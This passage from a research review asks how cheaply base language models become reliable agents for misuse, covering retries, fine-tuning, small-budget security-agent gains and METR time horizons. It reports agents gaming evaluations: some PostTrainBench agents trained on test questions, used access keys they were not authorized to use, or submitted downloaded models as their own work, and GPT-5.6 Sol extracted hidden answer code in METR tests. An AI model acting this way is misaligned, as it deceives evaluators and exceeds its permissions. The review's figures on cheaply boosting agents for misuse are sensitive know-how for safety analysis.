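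Zhai and colleagues found a stronger result when they compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on expert solutions, using the same 200 training questions. The fine-tuned model solved only 73 of the 100 test questions. It missed nine that the model trained with reinforcement learning solved, and solved one that the other model missed. In 64 attempts per question, the fine-tuned model tried about 15 different sequences of searches, compared with 40 for the starting model. Rerunning an agent helps little if it repeats the same search, so training on examples can make an agent neater while reducing what a user gains from retries.

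### What reinforcement learning changes in an agent

In a larger study from November 2026, *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues found a clearer advantage for trained agents. They trained agents on four kinds of task: crossing a grid of ice without falling into holes, revising a program after seeing test results, calling software tools, and querying a database. The trained agents stayed ahead of the starting models as the number of attempts grew, up to 128 in the main experiments.

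Their lead depended on having enough turns. The table shows the share of tasks that the smaller model solved in eight attempts, with a quarter of the usual turns and with the full number.

| Task | Quarter of the turns, before training | Quarter of the turns, after training | All turns, before training | All turns, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing the ice | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |
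| Revising a program | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
| Calling tools | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
| Querying a database | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |

To find out why, Zhu and colleagues put both versions of the model in the same situations and compared their next actions. They could do this only for crossing the ice, where a program can calculate the best move, and for revising code, where tests can score every version. The trained model's action was better in 42.8% of situations on the ice and 46.8% in programming. On average, its individual steps were no better than before training, and possibly slightly worse.

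The result reversed when the researchers introduced a mistake just before the comparison. The trained model then chose better in 65.7% of cases on the ice and 67.3% in programming. It also finished more of the tasks from those positions, 51.3% against 38.6% on the ice and 38.5% against 22.9% in programming. The mistakes were artificial. On the ice they were random bad moves, and in programming a smaller model damaged the code. They may be easier or harder to fix than an agent's own mistakes.

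Qin and colleagues' base-model agents also fell furthest behind their post-trained versions in recovery, making a valid new edit after a failed test about half as often. The two findings are consistent, because the ability to recover matters most where a user can't undo the mistake.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how probable the trained agent's behaviour was under the starting model, this time on command-line tasks. Individual actions were fairly ordinary, with an average negative log-probability (higher means less probable) of 12.2, compared with 10.3 for the starting model's own actions. But small differences add up over a long run. For complete successful runs by the trained agent, the difference in log-probability between the two models reached about 228, so the trained model was about 10⁹⁹ times as likely as the starting model to write exactly that text.

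This doesn't make resampling hopeless, because nobody needs exactly that text. There are countless ways to word a thought or order a few harmless commands, and many of them complete the same task. Even the starting model's own successful runs were far more probable under the trained model, with a difference of about 26, or a factor of some 200 billion, yet the starting model had produced them. The figure of 10⁹⁹ therefore supports the idea that training joins plausible steps into runs that the starting model would rarely write, but it doesn't show how many attempts a task would take, for which the success rates in the table are a much better guide.

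These results also probably describe agents that had some post-training to begin with. Zhu and colleagues call their starting models "base", but list them as Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Qwen adds "-Base" to the names of pretraining-only models, such as the Qwen3-4B-Base that Zhang and colleagues used, and the plain names normally refer to post-trained models. In an additional experiment, the "base" was a Llama model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning. Neither this study nor Zhai and colleagues' therefore measures the full difference between a true base model and a trained agent.

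The weakness under tight budgets may also be temporary. Zhu and colleagues largely removed it by varying the number of turns during training, which raised the score at a quarter of the budget from 28.7% to 37.6% on the ice task and from 29.2% to 38.1% in programming.

### Recognising the successful attempt

A user who makes many attempts still has to find a good one. In 2024, Brown and colleagues tested how well majority voting and reward models, which are trained to score answers, could do this. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of a set of mathematics problems in 100 attempts per problem, and to 98.4% in 10,000. The best selection method picked a correct answer for 40.5% of the problems from 100 attempts and 41.4% from 10,000, so the additional attempts barely improved the answers it selected.

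Bug fixing went much better because each project's tests could identify a successful fix. Brown and colleagues ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a post-trained model, as an agent on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bug-fixing tasks. It solved 15.9% of the tasks with one attempt at each and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time.

Tests can pass incorrect programs. Stroebl and colleagues checked programs that had passed HumanEval's original tests against a much larger set of tests, and found that weaker models' programs were wrong more often than stronger models' were. Resampling some weak models until a program passed the original tests could never match a single attempt by GPT-4o, because the programs that passed were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts.

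Iyengar's later figures can be consistent with this because they measure something different. Iyengar counted how many wrong programs pass the original tests, and found that the share rose from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues counted how many passing programs are wrong, which also depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%. With Iyengar's rates, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs would be wrong, but only 3% of the strong model's, because the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs to begin with.

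Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if accepting a wrong program does damage. They gave one point for a correct program and subtracted up to eight for a wrong one that passed. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even if running the model cost nothing, because a passing program is most likely to be wrong on the problems that take many attempts. When a wrong program did more damage than a correct one did good, some weak models scored best by making no attempts.

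For a misuser, that damage is slight on a private copy of a program and much greater in a live attack.

When no tests exist, developers usually use another language model to judge an agent's attempts. Iyengar analysed this method in October 2026, using 22 attempts by a 32-billion-weight coding agent at each of 492 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A language model read each proposed fix and estimated the probability that it was correct. Iyengar then compared these estimates with the results of each project's real tests.

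With one attempt per task, the agent solved 32.5% of tasks without the judge, but only 25.1% when the program discarded every fix that the judge rated below 50%. The judge rejected too many good fixes, and there was no second attempt to replace them. The judge became useful with more attempts. Averaged over budgets from one to 16 attempts, using the best cutoff for each budget solved about 3.6 percentage points more tasks than picking an attempt at random. Retries can help much more when real tests select the attempt. In ASAP, the base version of Qwen3.5-35B gained 22 points from eight attempts.

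Adding judges doesn't reliably fix the problem. Iyengar compared one judge with a majority vote of nine calls to a pool of eight judging models. On MATH-500, the vote made little difference to the share of problems solved (−0.3 to +0.1 points) because the judges often accepted the same wrong answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it added 1.2 points with four attempts per question and 4.8 with 64. A user would have to test the judges on similar problems with known answers to learn whether voting would help.

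Judging single steps is difficult too. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol, a strong commercial model, rate every action an agent took, for use in training. They found that its ratings were not consistently good across tasks, particularly in the more realistic tool-calling environment. A judge good enough to train an agent need not be the same as one good enough to pick the best attempt, but this result is evidence against the idea that a second model can easily supervise every action a base model takes.

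### What retries buy, and at what price

Resampling alone comes closest to replacing reinforcement learning on self-contained problems with a reliable automatic check, such as puzzles and short programs. On the AIME, the base model needed only a few extra attempts, and its shorter answers limited the extra computation. Few of the projects that would worry a government are self-contained and can be checked this way.

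For longer work that a user can restart and test, retries close much of the gap at prices that would deter almost no one. Brown and colleagues paid about 0.7 cents per attempt in 2024. At that price, the first five attempts at each task cost about 12 cents per bug fixed. Continuing to 250 attempts would have cost about $6.70 for each additional bug fixed, which is more than fifty times as much but still trivial. However, their model was post-trained, and ASAP's results suggest that retries would close less of the gap for a base model.

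Checking the attempts can cost far more than generating them. Without a test, a person who needs ten minutes to judge each result would take more than 40 hours to judge 250. Language-model judges are much cheaper, but in Iyengar's agent experiment they recovered only a few percentage points.

Resampling helps least on stateful tasks, where the agent itself has to recover from its mistakes. Reinforcement learning improved that ability in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, so for these tasks, the case that unreliability limits misuse rather than only delaying it depends on how much training a base model needs to learn to recover.

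## Experiments on what a small budget adds: scaffolds, prompts and fine-tuning

Besides retrying, a person with a modest amount of money can rewrite the prompt, improve the scaffold or train the model a little further. If a few hundred dollars can make a base model into a reliable agent, unreliability will only briefly delay misuse once the weights are public. If it takes an AI lab's post-training budget, unreliability will limit misuse by most individuals, but not by companies or governments.

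### Warnings from 2023

METR, then called ARC Evals, built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude for *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) and gave them 12 tasks related to surviving and spreading without human help. The agents completed only the easiest. In one long run, an agent researched the wrong person, who had the same name as its target.

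Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless warned that their results "do not upper-bound the risk from a particular model". Someone else could fine-tune the same model, write a better scaffold, or build tools that make websites easier for a model to use. They expected fine-tuning to produce much more competent agents even if it was meant for something else, such as making a helpful assistant. They advised judging a planned model by the strongest agent that people might build from it.

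That advice is hard to follow without some idea of how much such improvements add. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for them, the compute-equivalent gain:

CEG = C′ / C.

Here C is the computation used to train the model, and C′ is the computation a model of the same family would need to reach the improved model's score without the improvement. For example, developers fine-tuned Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the computation used for pretraining.

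Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed helped more than a 5-fold increase in training computation would have, and many helped more than a 20-fold increase. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training computation, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt took no training, and on one set of language tests it helped more than a 26-fold increase in training computation.

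Davidson and colleagues estimated these ratios from other people's papers, often with confounding factors, and ran no experiments themselves, so they put little confidence in any single figure. Each gain also applies to only one kind of test. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 on that task but none on many other language tests. Some improvements also shift computation from training to use. One agent scaffold had a gain above 10 on programming problems but took about 80 times as much computation to run.

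One percent of a model's training cost can still be a large sum. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the computation used to train GPT-4, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. Most individuals could afford the smaller amount but not the larger. The models in the survey are now obsolete, and the figures provide little evidence about base models as agents. But the survey recommended that developers leave a margin for later improvements when they decide whether a model is safe to release, and its findings are a good reason to do so.

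### Security exercises for under $36

In May 2025, Wei and colleagues measured what a small, fixed budget could add in computer security, where misuse is a real concern. They tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct on capture-the-flag exercises, security puzzles in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text. Qwen had already trained this model to follow instructions, so the experiment started from a post-trained agent rather than a base model.

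The main exercises came from a competition for high-school students. Wei and colleagues used 54 for practice and 36 for the test. The agent averaged 58% on the test exercises in a single attempt of up to 20 rounds. They then asked how far someone could raise that score with eight hours on an H100, a graphics processor that data centres rent for a few dollars an hour, and no help from an expert or a stronger model. The person could run more attempts, allow more rounds per attempt, have the model rewrite its own prompt after a failure, fine-tune it on its own successes, or have it propose changes to the scaffold.

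Rewriting the prompt after each failure worked best, ahead of simply trying again. For less than $36, it raised the success rate from 58% to over 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%. On 36 exercises, that is about eight more solved.

Part of this gain comes from counting success differently. The 58% is for one attempt, whereas the higher figure counts an exercise as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. A patient person could solve that many exercises by rerunning the agent, but the agent may be no more likely to succeed on its first try.

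Wei and colleagues also found diminishing returns when they raised the number of attempts from 1 to 10 and the number of rounds from 10 to 30, on these exercises and two other sets of security puzzles. In longer runs, the agent often got stuck repeating the same command, as base models do.

The fine-tuning result is more surprising because it used so little data. Wei and colleagues ran the agent once on the practice exercises, kept the 33 successful attempts, and trained the model on them for five passes. The fine-tuned model beat the original on the test exercises at every number of attempts they tried. Training for ten passes further raised the model's single-attempt score on the practice exercises, but its attempts became more alike, so it gained less from retries.

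All this applies mainly to settings that a person can restart. When there is only one try, the person can still fine-tune the model or change the scaffold beforehand, but has to collect practice tasks and test many variants, which takes much more computation. Wei and colleagues conclude that on a small budget, most of the added risk comes from methods that usually work only in restartable settings. The $36 result is good evidence that unreliability is cheap to overcome in those settings, but weak evidence about live targets, where the effects of mistakes persist.

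### Fine-tuning true base models

Two studies from October 2026 fine-tuned true base models and tested them on whole tasks. Qin and colleagues gave four of their base models the same light fine-tuning on 70,000 examples and ran each three times on SWE-bench Verified. The table compares the results with the unmodified models' scores in ASAP.

| Base model | Before, one attempt | Before, four attempts | After, one attempt | After, three attempts |
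|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-26B | 7.1% | 17.6% | 18.7% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.4% | 18.4% | 19.6% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9% | 38.8% | 24.6% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.2% | 50.2% | 37.5% | 53.2% |

Fine-tuning helped the two weaker models slightly more than making four attempts instead of one, but it helped the two stronger models less than a second attempt did. For example, the unmodified Qwen3.5-35B solved 42.8% of tasks when given two attempts. Fine-tuning probably helped less there partly because the newer Qwen models were already familiar with agent formats.

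But the comparison probably understates what the fine-tuning added. The fine-tuned models worked in SWE-agent, while the unmodified ones had ASAP's borrowed opening steps. Without those steps, Qwen3.5-35B solved only 24% of a sample. Qin and colleagues also chose their recipe to compare models under equal conditions, not to get the best score.

Yu and colleagues trained three base models more heavily, on 16.8 billion tokens from an internal NVIDIA corpus, with much larger gains.

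| Base model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Developer's own post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano | 0.0% | 28.5% | 38.8% |
| Nemotron Super | 0.0% | 53.1% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 20.2% | 61.2% | 69.2% |

All these figures are for single attempts. The same recipe closed between 73% and 88% of the gap between each base model and its developer's finished version. Nemotron Super went from solving none of the tasks to solving more than half. The gains look larger than they are because the starting scores of zero were due in large part to malformed actions. The developers' scores also come from different test setups. Even so, this is the strongest evidence so far against a lasting limit on agents built from a given set of weights. It is also more relevant to stateful tasks than the results on retries are, because the fine-tuned models get no second attempt.

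Both studies report how many tasks the fine-tuned models solved, but not how often they recovered after a failed test. An agent that solves 61% of tasks in one try presumably recovers more often than one that solves 20%, but it might just make fewer mistakes.

### Ten hours on one graphics processor

Fine-tuning takes skill as well as money, and AI agents can now supply some of the skill. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, March 2026) gave AI agents a small base model and ten hours on one H100 to raise its score on a test. The agents had internet access but got no training data, starter code or recipe. The study combined four base models of up to about 4 billion weights with seven tests, covering mathematics, science, programming, function calling, creative writing and health advice.

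In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Gemma-3-4B to write short programs. It found a public dataset and started training on about 200,000 examples, but the job would have exceeded the ten-hour limit and eventually timed out. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed an error that stopped the finished model from loading, and trained again. This raised the model's score from 0% to 37.3%. The run took nine hours and twenty minutes, and the agent's fees cost $4.62.

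Overall, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the models' weighted average only from 7.5% to 23.2%, while the developers' own post-trained versions averaged 51.1%. Adding worked examples to the prompt brought the untrained models to 18.1%, so about two thirds of the best agent's gain was available without any training.

The exception was function calling, which tests whether a model can write a single correct call to a tool. The base models succeeded 1.5% of the time. Opus 4.6 raised that to 75.9% on average, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89%, compared with 67% for the version that Google had post-trained. The agent had only one skill to teach, whereas Google was training a general assistant. Malformed actions are therefore among the cheapest failures to fix in a base-model agent.

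Scores have risen since then. *ANDES* (2026) gave an agent running on GLM-4.7 a tool for writing its own training data, and the agent scored 33.4%. GLM-4.7 had scored 7.5% in the original study, no better than the unmodified base models. In November 2026, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.0% for its own system, in which several agents plan, run and criticise the training experiments. That system scored 92% on function calling, above the official models' 85%, but only 11.4% on the AIME, where the official models scored 29.2%, and 34.7% on creative writing, where they scored 70.2%.

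The agents no longer seem to struggle much with the mechanics of training. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examined 1,338 runs and found that the agents improved on the base model on every test and were limited mainly by their choice of strategy. Agents tend to pick a familiar method and adjust the details. In TrainExplorer's own measurements, Claude Code, a widely used coding agent, changed its strategy only 9.5% of the time, compared with 37.5% for TrainExplorer.

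None of these tests involves a long task in an agent loop. A model that can write one correct tool call may still produce the wrong one at the tenth step, as the Tencent model often did before it was trained on agent trajectories. PostTrainBench is therefore stronger evidence that a novice can get a model trained than that the trained model will be a competent agent.

Rank and colleagues also caught some agents cheating by training on the test questions, using access keys they had found but weren't authorized to use, or downloading a post-trained model and submitting it as their own work. Anyone can download such a model, and for these four models doing so gives better results than ten hours of training. A base model therefore matters for misuse mainly when its developer hasn't published a post-trained version, or when that version refuses what the user wants.

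### How few examples are enough

Some researchers claim that a model needs very little data to become a good agent. In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GLM-4.5, a 355-billion-weight model, on 78 examples of software development and research work. Its score on AgencyBench, a set of ten long tasks of the same two kinds, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. Fine-tuning the same model on 10,000 examples from a public dataset of coding-agent work raised the score only to 47.8%, and fine-tuning on either of two other datasets lowered it below 45.1%.

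The 78 examples took a lot of work. Four doctoral students worked through each one with GPT-5 until the task was done, and the records average 42,400 tokens. The examples also closely resembled the test, AgencyBench. As an illustration, Xiao and colleagues use a request for a browser version of the board game Gomoku with computer opponents, which is nearly the same as one of AgencyBench's ten tasks.

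The improvement was much smaller on other tests. Xiao and colleagues report that the average across a wider set rose from 43.0% to 57.2%, but that set includes AgencyBench. On the seven outside tests alone, the scores they list average 45.6%, compared with 42.1% for the original model. Training on the 78 examples apparently made the model good at a particular kind of job and helped it only a little elsewhere.

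In a similar later study, *RSI-Prime*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected 350 complete records of agents training other models and fine-tuned GLM-5.3 on them. Its score on a version of PostTrainBench with six tests rose from 36.6 to 45.6, and to 48.2 when they stopped the model from learning from the poorer decisions in those records. This makes it more plausible that a few hundred good examples can improve an agent, although it doesn't replicate LIMI, because the model, the data and the task were all different. The examples were again hard to obtain, since Zheng and colleagues kept only experiments that had closed more than half of the gap between a base model and its official version.

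Both studies, like the one by Wei and colleagues with 33 examples, started from models that could already act as agents, so they show how little data it takes to specialise an agent. Turning a base model into an agent may take much more. Of the two studies that did this, one used 70,000 examples and the other used 16.8 billion tokens.

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can also make a model worse on others. Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, trained six sizes of Qwen3 to call tools, using three public datasets. They mainly used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. After training on one dataset, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, improved from 66.0% to 85.6% on new examples from that dataset. The 32-billion-weight model scored 78.3% without fine-tuning. But training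 the smallest model on a different dataset cut its score on those same examples to 45.5%.

Reinforcement learning did better when tested on a different dataset, but by less than one percentage point on average, and it took substantially more computation per example. All six models could already follow instructions, and the test covered individual calls rather than whole tasks. Still, someone who only wants reliable tool calls probably doesn't need reinforcement learning.

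### What it costs, and what still takes a large laboratory

Computation is now a minor expense in most of this work. The table compares the small budgets with the official post-training of Olmo 3, which has 32 billion weights.

| Work | Processor time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues: improving a security agent | 8 hours | under $36 |
| Rank and colleagues: an AI agent trains one small model | up to 10 hours | under $60, including fees for the agent |
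| Yu and colleagues: fine-tuning Qwen3.5-35B | about 420 hours | about $1,300 |
| Olmo 3: official post-training | about 221,000 hours | about $440,000 |

The figures for Qwen3.5-35B are a rough estimate. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each weight in use, and this model uses only about 3 billion of its weights for each token. Training on 16.8 billion tokens therefore takes about 3 × 10²⁰ operations. An H100 doing 2 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about a fifth of its peak, would need about 420 hours, which would cost about $1,260 at $3 an hour. Training a model that used 32 billion weights for every token would cost about ten times as much, which is still a small fraction of the cost of Olmo 3's post-training.

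Data is a bigger obstacle. If NVIDIA's corpus consisted entirely of agent records as long as those in LIMI, 16.8 billion tokens would be about 400,000 records. Producing them at ten cents each would cost $40,000, about 30 times as much as the training. A person could use public datasets instead, but two of the three that Xiao and colleagues tried made their model worse. The 70,000 examples in Qin and colleagues' recipe would be much easier to collect, but training on them produced a much smaller gain.

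Larger models are also harder to fine-tune. Ordinary fine-tuning needs about 16 bytes of memory for each weight, so a model with 355 billion weights needs 5.7 terabytes, the memory of about 70 H100s. Renting them would cost only a few hundred dollars an hour, but most people don't have the experience to get 70 processors to train one model together. LoRA needs far less memory, though the model itself still has to fit in memory.

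Pretraining is still too expensive for nearly everyone, so only developers can do more of it. Large laboratories also keep an advantage in broad post-training, where a model has to do well at many things at once, and in reinforcement learning on long tasks, which needs thousands of working environments with reliable tests. The small-budget experiments don't suggest that someone with a few thousand dollars could match them in either. But someone misusing a model for one narrow purpose doesn't need a good general assistant, and cheap training works best for narrow purposes.

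The cost of computation is a weak barrier for most individuals. The lack of good data and experience is a stronger one, but it weakens whenever somebody publishes a better dataset, a better training recipe or a more capable agent for training models.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

All these methods build on abilities the model gained in pretraining, so developers can also try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data. This limits what a model knows rather than how steadily it acts. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by filtering out text related to biological threats and training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests, and still knew little about biological threats after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Filtering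 resisted fine-tuning more than ten times better than safeguards that developers add after pretraining. But 300 million tokens is less than a fiftieth of what Yu and colleagues used, and a well-funded group could train on more. The models could also use the missing information when it appeared in their prompt, so an agent with a search tool might look it up. Filtering also works better for specialised facts than for general skills, because a developer can't remove programming from the training data and still sell a model that fixes bugs.

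## Measurements of how fast the reliability gap closes

If unreliability only delays misuse, the length of the delay depends on how quickly agents improve. METR's time horizons are the best-known record of this improvement. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours completes about half of METR's two-hour tasks, usually in much less than two hours.

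### METR's time horizons

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and security to do most of the tasks against the clock, and averages their successful times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂ t.

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, P is the agent's chance of success, α reflects the agent's ability, and β is how steeply success falls each time the task doubles in length. METR finds the task lengths at which the curve passes through 50% and 80%.

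*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the best models' 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 196 days for the whole period and 131 days (just over four months) since 2023.

The best models then became too good for the tasks to measure them reliably. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warns that anything above 16 hours is unreliable on that set. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, gives METR's results from a newer set with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports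 that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives a figure of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability for the best models on 1 September 2026. Naam extrapolated this from an index of many benchmarks and quotes it only to argue that such figures are far too high for real work.

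Cheating makes time-horizon estimates more uncertain. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated. A misuser would have the same problem with an agent that passed a check without doing the job.

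The doubling time is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The delay depends on the doubling time and the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons, and an error that stretches all the human times equally changes neither. Giving harder tasks to more skilled people could also distort the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR did this.

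### Turning reliability into months

Under the half-life model, an agent's 99% horizon is 1/69 of its 50% horizon. If the best agents now complete a task half the time, horizons must therefore grow 69-fold before agents complete it 99% of the time. That is about 6.1 doublings, which would take roughly two years if horizons double every four months and about three and a half years if they double every seven.

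Measured 80% horizons can test the half-life model, which predicts that the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 32%, of the 50% horizon. In August 2025, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relayed METR's figures for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The model predicts 44 minutes at 80%. For OpenAI's earlier o3, it predicts 30 minutes, and METR measured 20. GPT-5's 80% horizon is therefore about 2.5 doublings below its 50% horizon, instead of the predicted 1.6. At four months per doubling, the 80% horizon would take ten months to reach the current 50% horizon, instead of six and a half.

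The table extends this to 99%. The last two rows use curves that pass through both of GPT-5's measured horizons. One is the type METR uses, and the other is the Weibull curve, in which the chance of failing per minute falls as the task goes on.

| Curve | Doublings from 50% to 99% | Wait at 3.6 months each | Wait at 4 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life model | 6.1 | 22 months | 24 months | 43 months |
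| METR's type, through GPT-5's horizons | 8.1 | 29 months | 33 months | 57 months |
| Weibull, through GPT-5's horizons | 9.2 | 33 months | 37 months | 64 months |

However, the measured gap doesn't rule out the half-life model. METR (2026) cautions that its curve is very sensitive to results on very easy tasks, which tends to lower 80% horizons and raise 50% horizons. For recent models, reasonable alternatives raise the 80% horizon by up to 100% and cut the 50% horizon by up to 35%. If the same applies to GPT-5, its 80% horizon could be from 25 to 50 minutes, a range that includes the predicted 44.

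Another reason not to rely on the 25-minute figure is that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a slight change in an agent's success rate changes its horizon a lot within that range. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found this by refitting METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. Their finding also means that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

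METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, which have grown at similar rates to each other. Every figure in the table depends on that expectation being right.

The delay also differs from task to task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A misuser faces no delay on the tasks it always solves. On the mixed group, retries may be enough if the user can restart the task and check the result. Only the tasks it always failed call for a better model or better preparation, and some of those may just need more attempts.

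### Whether the pace holds outside the tests

The doubling time may be shrinking. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. If the estimate is right and other developers speed up similarly, the waits in the table could roughly halve.

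Evidence from real work points in the opposite direction. METR's tasks are self-contained and scored automatically, and the agents it tests do worse when the work is messier or when people judge the whole result. Naam compared forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google on tasks that employees give to agents. Faisal reports that the 80% horizon, after an adjustment, was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's series for the same models were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations implied.

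Some of this gap may come from the tasks people choose to delegate. If a fifth of those tasks are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, no agent can reach 80% success at any task length. Naam responds to a version of this objection. The data also come from only two companies, but other tests found weaknesses on real work too. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

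How fast the reliability gap closes for misuse therefore depends on the kind of project. Looking for a flaw in a private copy of a program is close to what METR measures. Deceiving a suspicious person for weeks is closer to the messy work, where the gap will probably take longer to close and nobody has a good series of measurements.

### Better scaffolds or better models

An agent's score can rise because the model improved or because somebody wrote a better scaffold, the software around the model. A misuser can add a new scaffold to weights already on their computer, but they can get a better model only when somebody publishes new weights.

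METR's series mostly reflects differences between models rather than scaffolds. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran most of the models in the same scaffold, with slight changes for two. METR also tunes the setup on a small set of practice tasks before each measurement, so the scaffold isn't perfectly constant.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test built from unfamiliar interactive environments, have risen both with new models and with changes to the test setup. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's results as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb". New models therefore added about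 70 points in eight months, and changing the setup raised the same model's score by another 30. Comparing scores from different setups can also rank models in the wrong order. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9% for the older GPT-6 Astra, which would look much better than its successor if compared with only the 70.3%.

METR's curve can be used to convert such gains roughly into months. GPT-5's two horizons imply β ≈ 0.56, so a change that raises the log-odds of success, ln(P/(1 − P)), by 0.56 equals one doubling of the time horizon. Its vendor's scaffold raised Claude Sonnet 4's score on SWE-bench Verified from 64.9% to 72.7%, which equals about 0.65 doublings, or two and a half months of progress at four months per doubling. For the base version of Qwen3.5-35B, switching from JSON to the mixed format in Qin and colleagues' scaffold equals about 17 months. Neither conversion is precise,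 because the coding tasks differ from METR's, but the difference between the two gains is large.

The base model probably gained more because post-trained models have already practised with common formats, so a new scaffold has fewer malformed actions to prevent. The effect of format also makes the date of first success a poor guide to what base models can do. A tester who used JSON might wait more than a year for a model that could do what the existing one already did in a better format.

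Testing in a single scaffold can also hide a model's progress. Singhal and colleagues found a much larger benefit from agent trajectories when they measured it across six scaffolds than in OpenHands alone.

### Whether larger models stay on course for longer

If drift disappeared as models grew, a misuser would only have to wait. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by running models many times on the same question, usually at least 30 times, and splitting their errors into two parts:

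error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of a model's error that recurs, as when it keeps picking the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes from run to run. Their measure of incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it ranges from 0, where every error is consistent, to 1, where every error is erratic.

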